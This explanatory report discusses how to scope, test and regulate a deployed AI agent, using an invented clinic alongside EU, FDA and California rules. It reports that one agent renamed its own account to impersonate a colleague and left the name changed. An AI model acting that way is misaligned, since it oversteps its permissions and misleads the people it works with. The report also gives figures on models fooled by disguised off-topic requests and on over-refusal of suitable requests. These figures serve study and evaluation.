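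False alarms barely change the agent's success rate if they occur at random, but they give staff more work. At a false alarm rate of 30%, staff would handle 39% of all messages. Because staff are less accurate than the agent on tested types, the clinic's overall success rate could fall just below 0.75. False alarms may not be random, however, because a detector that reacts to length might divert long, clear messages that the agent handles well. If every false alarm in the 10% row were a message the agent would have handled correctly, its success rate on the rest would fall to between 0.763 and 0.782.

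Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models recognise requests outside a stated purpose. They instructed models to act as agents with one job, such as scheduling medical appointments, then asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. Some of these questions were disguised as requests the agent should accept.

| Model | Suitable requests accepted | Plain unsuitable questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
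|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Newer models may do better. If the clinic's detector caught five-symptom messages as often as GPT-5 refused disguised questions, it would only just reach 62%. But five-symptom messages pose a different problem from disguised questions, because they are on the right subject and are unusual only in that nobody tested messages like them. The clinic would therefore have to measure its own detector on labelled messages.

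An evaluation should measure both missed cases and false alarms, because a change that reduces one can increase the other. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the agent's purpose after each question, Llama 3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions and still accepted 98% of suitable requests. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but accepted only 57% of suitable requests, down from 97%.

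A single mistake can also make later ones more likely. As an agent answering staff questions about human resources, Llama 3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at first, but only 3% immediately after answering one. The clinic could reduce this risk by running its detector in a fresh session for every message. The method in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) looks for signs of an out-of-scope request in a model's internal activity, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's output.

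Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining a capable but unverified safety system with a simpler backup that engineers can verify. At the clinic, a model could classify most messages, and a fixed list of phrases such as "chest pain" could trigger the emergency notice regardless of the model's output. The list would cause false alarms and would miss a patient who reported feeling "a bit odd", but it would still work when the model misclassified an obvious emergency.

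### Stopping halfway through a task

A self-driving car can usually stop at the side of the road, but a software agent that stops may leave a task half done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended 81 turns later. Nobody restored the account's name. Stopping the agent earlier would have saved time but not corrected the name.

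Returning an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, doesn't reverse its effects on other systems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as both returning to a checkpoint and taking compensating actions, such as refunding a payment. According to *POLAR* (2026), this approach comes from the saga, a 1987 database method in which each step has a matching action that undoes it.

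Rollback also doesn't help if the agent then repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so it would have recurred. The study could not examine harm to outside systems because none of the runs caused any.

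Retrying an action can cause it to happen twice. Ordinary software can prevent this by labeling a request so that the receiving system ignores duplicates. But a language model writes the request again when it retries, perhaps differently, so the label may not match and the clinic agent could book the same patient twice.

Other people may also have acted on the agent's work. In *DART*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a system that restores a checkpoint only if later work that depends on it will remain valid. If the clinic agent cancels an appointment and another patient takes the slot, the agent can't safely restore the old calendar.

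Delaying an irreversible action is often easier than undoing it. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) holds such actions back until software has checked the task as a whole. The clinic agent could prepare a reply and a booking together, then send the reply only after the booking succeeds. It should not hold back an urgent alert this way, because the delay could harm the patient.

The order of steps matters too. To move an appointment, the agent should book the new slot before it cancels the old one, so that if it stops in between, the patient has two appointments instead of none. The table gives fallbacks for this and other interruptions at the invented clinic.

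| Last completed step | What remains | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a message | A patient without an answer | Pass the message to staff and show the emergency notice |
| Booking a new appointment | Two appointments | Keep both until staff cancel one |
| Sending an alert | A patient who may need urgent help | Keep the alert open and call the person on duty |
| Sending a wrong reply | Advice that the patient may already have followed | Have a nurse phone the patient |

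Most of these fallbacks need a person, so the agent should not start a task it might have to hand over when nobody is available.

### Drift and new model versions

The conditions an agent encounters may change over time, even if it stays within its written limits. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish drift in the environment from drift in what the model generates, such as plans unlike those in its tests.

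Suppose the share of five-symptom messages at the rural clinic doubles to 30%. With the same detector, the agent would accept 73% of messages and would still pass, with a success rate between 0.767 and 0.808, but staff would receive 27% of messages instead of 13.5%. The clinic can watch for a rise in the share sent to staff, although more false alarms could also cause one. A new kind of message that the detector didn't recognise might not change that share, so the clinic would also need the random audits it uses to check the grader.

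Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions move away from those tested. For text, this requires a way to measure the distance between meanings, which researchers still lack. Until they have one, the clinic could set simple rules, such as retesting the agent if staff receive more than 20% of messages.

A new model version can change many of the estimates at once. Bensalem and colleagues note that the structure of the checks carries over to a new model, but the probabilities do not, because the new model may fail in different cases. At the clinic, the booking permissions would remain valid if the tools stayed the same. The agent's success rate would need new tests, and so would the detector's 90% figure if the detector used the same model as the agent. Nurses might also respond differently if the new agent sent more alerts.

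Some of these tests are small. If the clinic ran the detector on 50 labelled five-symptom messages and it diverted 45, the estimate would be 90%, give or take about 8 points, which is well above the required 62%. The clinic would also have to run the detector on messages of the tested types to measure false alarms.

If the agent and the detector share a model, one update could make both worse on the same messages. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models for different layers, but models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses. The clinic can keep the agent running during the new tests if the supplier still offers the old version.

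## Dividing responsibility between developers and local deployers

The rural clinic can retest its agent after an update only if the developer tells it that the model has changed. It also depends on the developer for information about the model, its tests and where it tends to fail. The clinic itself knows its patients, its staff and the rules they work under.

In the invented example, the developer may have noticed that the agent does worse on messages that list more symptoms. The rural receptionists know that patients who live far away save up their complaints. Neither fact is alarming by itself, but together they mean that the agent could fail on 15% of the clinic's messages. Nobody will realise this until the developer and the receptionists compare what they know.

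### What each party can supply

Showing that the test results apply to the rural clinic requires evidence from three organisations, because the city clinic also knows things that the developer does not.

| Part of the argument | Who can supply it | What they should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The rural clinic gets the agent that evaluators tested | Developer | Versions of the model, instructions and tools, and notice before any of them changes |
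| Source results | Developer | Tests and successes for each message type, the grader's error rates, and any cues that could have revealed the test |
| Conditions during the tests | City clinic | Nurses' hours, and which alerts they reviewed |
| Mix of cases in the target | Rural clinic | Counts of each message type, including types missing from the tests |
| Differences between the settings | All three | Anything that might affect the results, even if nobody has measured it |
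| Limits and fallback | Developer for the software, rural clinic for the staff | Which limits the software enforces, and who takes over at what hours |

Developers and clinics both have reasons to withhold some of this information. If a developer publishes its test messages, they may end up in the training data of later models, and a clinic can't freely share its patients' messages. But the calculation requires only counts and success rates for each type of message. Even counts need some care in a small village, where a single message about a rare condition could identify the patient.

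The list of differences is the hardest item to get because neither side already has one. The developer and the clinics could each write a list independently, then go through the lists together.

Some of the evidence may be unavailable to all three. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by who governs the interacting agents. One organisation may govern them all, several may share agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet under no common authority. At each step, the deploying organisation holds fewer of the controls. If rural patients start using their own AI assistants to write to the clinic, its agent will be reading text from systems that neither the clinic nor the developer controls. The old counts of message types might then no longer be a good guide.

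### A checklist for the reviewer

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a "Validity Case", a written argument that links each claim to its evidence and names a responsible provider, deployer and assessor. The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it fails. The deployer justifies using the system locally, and the assessor judges whether the combined evidence supports that use.

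The assessor can reach four findings. If the claim has no clear meaning, it has to be rewritten or withdrawn. If the claim is clear but the evidence is insufficient, the deployer gathers more evidence, narrows the use or waits. If the evidence supports a bounded use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the deployer suspends the system and reconsiders past decisions.

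The checklist below turns this into questions about the clinic agent.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the claim name the task, patients, tools, hours, version and measure of success? | Reject it until someone rewrites it |
| Did evaluators test this version with these tools? | Reject it until they do |
| Did the tests include every type of message the clinic receives? | Narrow it to the tested types, or test the rest |
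| Have the parties compared their lists of differences, and adjusted for each one or set a bound on it? | Narrow it to cases the other differences don't affect, or reject it |
| Does the low end of the estimate meet the clinic's requirement, and does each dangerous type meet its own minimum? | Narrow it to the types that pass |
| Have people checked a random sample of the grader's verdicts on this clinic's messages? | Reject the success rate until they have |
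| Can software or staff recognise cases outside the domain, and is someone free to take them? | Narrow it to the cases and hours where this is true |
| Can a named person switch the agent off, and is there a list of changes that require new tests? | Reject it until both exist |

The reviewer accepts the domain only if every answer is yes. The paper warns against averaging the answers into a single score, because a strong answer to one question can't make up for a weak answer to another.

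Suppose the developer claims that the agent handles 80% of the rural clinic's messages correctly. The claim fails the third question because of the five-symptom messages, and the fifth because the agent handles only 60% of urgent messages correctly. The reviewer could narrow the domain to appointments and routine questions, and have a sorter send everything else to staff.

Of every 1,000 rural messages, 300 are urgent, and the agent would mishandle 120 of them under the original claim. If the sorter sent 95% of urgent messages to staff, 15 would still reach the agent. At its usual rate the agent would mishandle 6 of those, but it could mishandle all 15, because the urgent messages that the sorter misses may be the least obvious ones. The reviewer therefore needs the sorter's miss rate before accepting the narrower claim. The reviewer should also ask how well staff handle urgent messages,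 since the 70% they achieve is an average over all types. If staff miss many urgent messages, sending them more of these won't make those patients much safer.

According to the paper, a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do, so the clinic should build its limits into the software and staff procedures. The paper also acknowledges that a completed template gives no assurance by itself. It is still unclear whether reviewers working this way would reach consistent decisions.

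### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU AI Act already ties its strictest rules to a bounded use. *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material help define this purpose.

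A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that requires outside assessment under the laws in Annex I. The clinic agent might qualify under either rule, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage and some medical software counts as a medical device.

The Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, whose contents resemble an operating domain. The instructions must include the system's purpose, the accuracy found in testing, circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the human oversight the system needs. Providers must also report performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate". The rural clinic would need results for each type of message, which the article doesn't clearly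 require.

Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If following the instructions may create a risk, the deployer must suspend use and report the problem. It must also ensure that input data are representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. A clinic has little control over what its patients write, so this duty may not require it to count message types before switching the agent on.

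An intended purpose can also be wider than the evidence for it. If the provider writes "patient messages at primary care clinics", the move from the city to the countryside stays within that purpose. "Messages naming up to three symptoms, at clinics with a nurse on duty" would be much closer to what the tests support.

### General-purpose systems and changes of purpose

A general-purpose assistant has no single intended use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT are high-risk simply because someone could use them for a listed purpose. One answer it sets out is that the user defines the tool's purpose by deciding how to use it, and so may take on the provider's obligations.

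The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more of the burden on the provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it. DLA Piper thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing. The draft seems closer to the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to the use the provider intends. However, the Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and even the final guidelines will not be binding.

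A deployer can become a provider by changing a system's purpose. Suppose the rural clinic buys a general office assistant that isn't high-risk and uses it to sort urgent messages. If that use is high-risk, the clinic takes on the provider's obligations for that system under the Commission's text of *Article 25*. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing.

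However, an original provider doesn't have to hand anything over if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The clinic would then have to provide the most evidence despite having the least. This exception may discourage clinics from using unsuitable tools, but it also gives developers a reason to exclude difficult uses instead of testing them.

The Act treats an update as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. This test is difficult to apply to an agent whose behaviour shifts gradually. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such drift. It advises providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions. The clinic agent's inventory would be short, covering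 bookings, cancellations, replies and alerts, but the inventory for an agent with command-line access could be very long.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026. The Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

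Which authority supervises an agent may also depend on who developed its model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both. A clinic agent that a small firm built on another company's model would not meet that condition.

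### Medical devices and driverless cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for stated indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients. For IDx-DR, an AI system authorised in 2018 to check for diabetic eye disease, the indications covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and also specified the camera. Doctors may generally use a device in other ways, so the indications limit what the manufacturer can claim more than what a clinic can do.

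A manufacturer can also agree on future updates with the FDA through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the tests for each one, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The EU Act similarly requires instructions for use to list any changes that the provider specified at the first assessment.

Such plans suit a manufacturer that decides for itself when to retrain its software. A firm that rents a language model can't describe a new version that the model's developer hasn't built yet. The firm could still specify the tests in advance, for example by promising that every new version will handle a certain share of urgent messages correctly before any clinic receives it. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept a plan that specified the tests but not the change.

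In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operating domain itself. A company must describe the roads, areas and conditions in which its cars will drive, and get the DMV's approval before they drive there without a human driver. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's approved area to much more of the Bay Area and Southern California. A year later, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

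| Legal form | Written limit | Who checks it first | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk system | Intended purpose and instructions for use | Often the provider, or an outside body for regulated products | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| US medical device | Indications for use | The FDA, except for many low-risk devices | New application, or a plan agreed in advance |
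| California driverless car | Operational design domain | The DMV | The DMV approves an extension or imposes a restriction |

The California system is the closest to what this clinic would need, but the regulator there can get nearly all the evidence from one company, which the clinic could not do. Waymo develops the driving system, tests it and runs the service.

### Claims about every possible input

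A developer might hope to avoid these separate approvals by claiming a single success rate for everything its agent does. Mathematically, this only requires giving each possible input a probability and averaging success over all inputs, weighted by those probabilities.

The clinic agent's overall rate was 88.5% with the city's mix of messages and 80% with the rural mix. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows which mix the next users will send.

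The validity paper argues that being able to define such a probability model does not justify using it. Past conversations alone can't establish what produces the next input, because that depends on users' choices, the interface and the model's own replies. For example, an assistant that answers health questions confidently may attract more of them. The developer therefore needs evidence that its chosen mix of inputs matches the intended use.

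Past use is sometimes a reasonable guide to that mix, as OpenAI's forecasts from replayed ChatGPT conversations suggest. But those forecasts covered one product with a large, continuing user base, and they provide little evidence about a clinic whose patients never appeared in the data.

Users can also affect the result, even when the inputs cover the right subjects. The paper cites an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those with a language model's help identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone. Some participants left out information, and some didn't follow good advice. A developer could not have found these problems from the model's score alone.

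### Approval for each use or general approval

A regulator could require approval for each use at each type of site, or approve an agent generally and rely on local monitoring. Separate approvals are easier to check, because a reviewer can compare a specific claim with specific evidence. They also take time, and delay does harm if the agent is better than what a clinic has now. If the rural clinic receives 1,000 messages a month and the agent would raise correct handling from 70% to 80%, the clinic mishandles 100 more messages for each month it waits.

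This work is hardest for small sites. Sorting 200 messages, labelling 50 of an untested type and auditing 100 runs would mean reading 350 items. At three minutes each, that would take a nurse 17.5 hours, and some of the work would recur with every new model. A network of 40 clinics could share much of it, but a clinic with two nurses would struggle. Tabassi and colleagues warn that the cost of evaluation limits who can do it. Small and remote clinics often differ most from the places where developers run their tests, so they may need local evidence the most.

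General approval would get the agent to those clinics sooner, but the first patients would bear the risk that the estimate was wrong. If the agent handled only 65% of messages correctly, the clinic would mishandle 50 more a month than before. A random audit of 10% of messages would probably reveal a problem that large within a few months.

Rare failures are a bigger concern. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake on 1 message in 500, and only an auditor would notice. If auditors read 10% of messages, about ten patients on average would receive such a reply before an auditor saw one. That would take about five months at 1,000 messages a month, and about two years at a clinic with 200.

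Clinics can reduce this risk by sharing what they find. If 20 clinics each monitor the agent separately, about ten patients at each could be affected before that clinic's auditors find the mistake, or 200 in total. If the clinics report to one another and all suspend the agent as soon as one of them finds a case, the expected total is about ten. This works only for failures the clinics have in common, not for one caused by a single clinic's unstaffed evening shift.

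It is probably best to divide the approval in the same way as the evidence. A regulator could review the developer's part once, including the software limits and the results for each type of case. Each site would then add a smaller local part, with more required where a mistake could do more harm. A wrong booking is usually easy to correct, so a clinic could let the agent start on bookings with monitoring but no local testing beforehand. It should not let the agent handle urgent messages until someone has tested it on that clinic's own urgent messages. The validity paper supports sharing the provider's evidence to avoid duplication, but not using it in place of a local justification.

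Clinics that can't afford the local part of the evaluation would need someone else to pay for it. The developer gains a customer from each approval, so it could reasonably contribute, but it should not choose the evaluator. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain independent evaluators. They also list the division of liability among developers, deployers, platforms and users as an open question. Until the law is clearer, the clinic's contract should state who pays if the agent fails within its written domain and who pays if it fails when the clinic uses it outside that domain.
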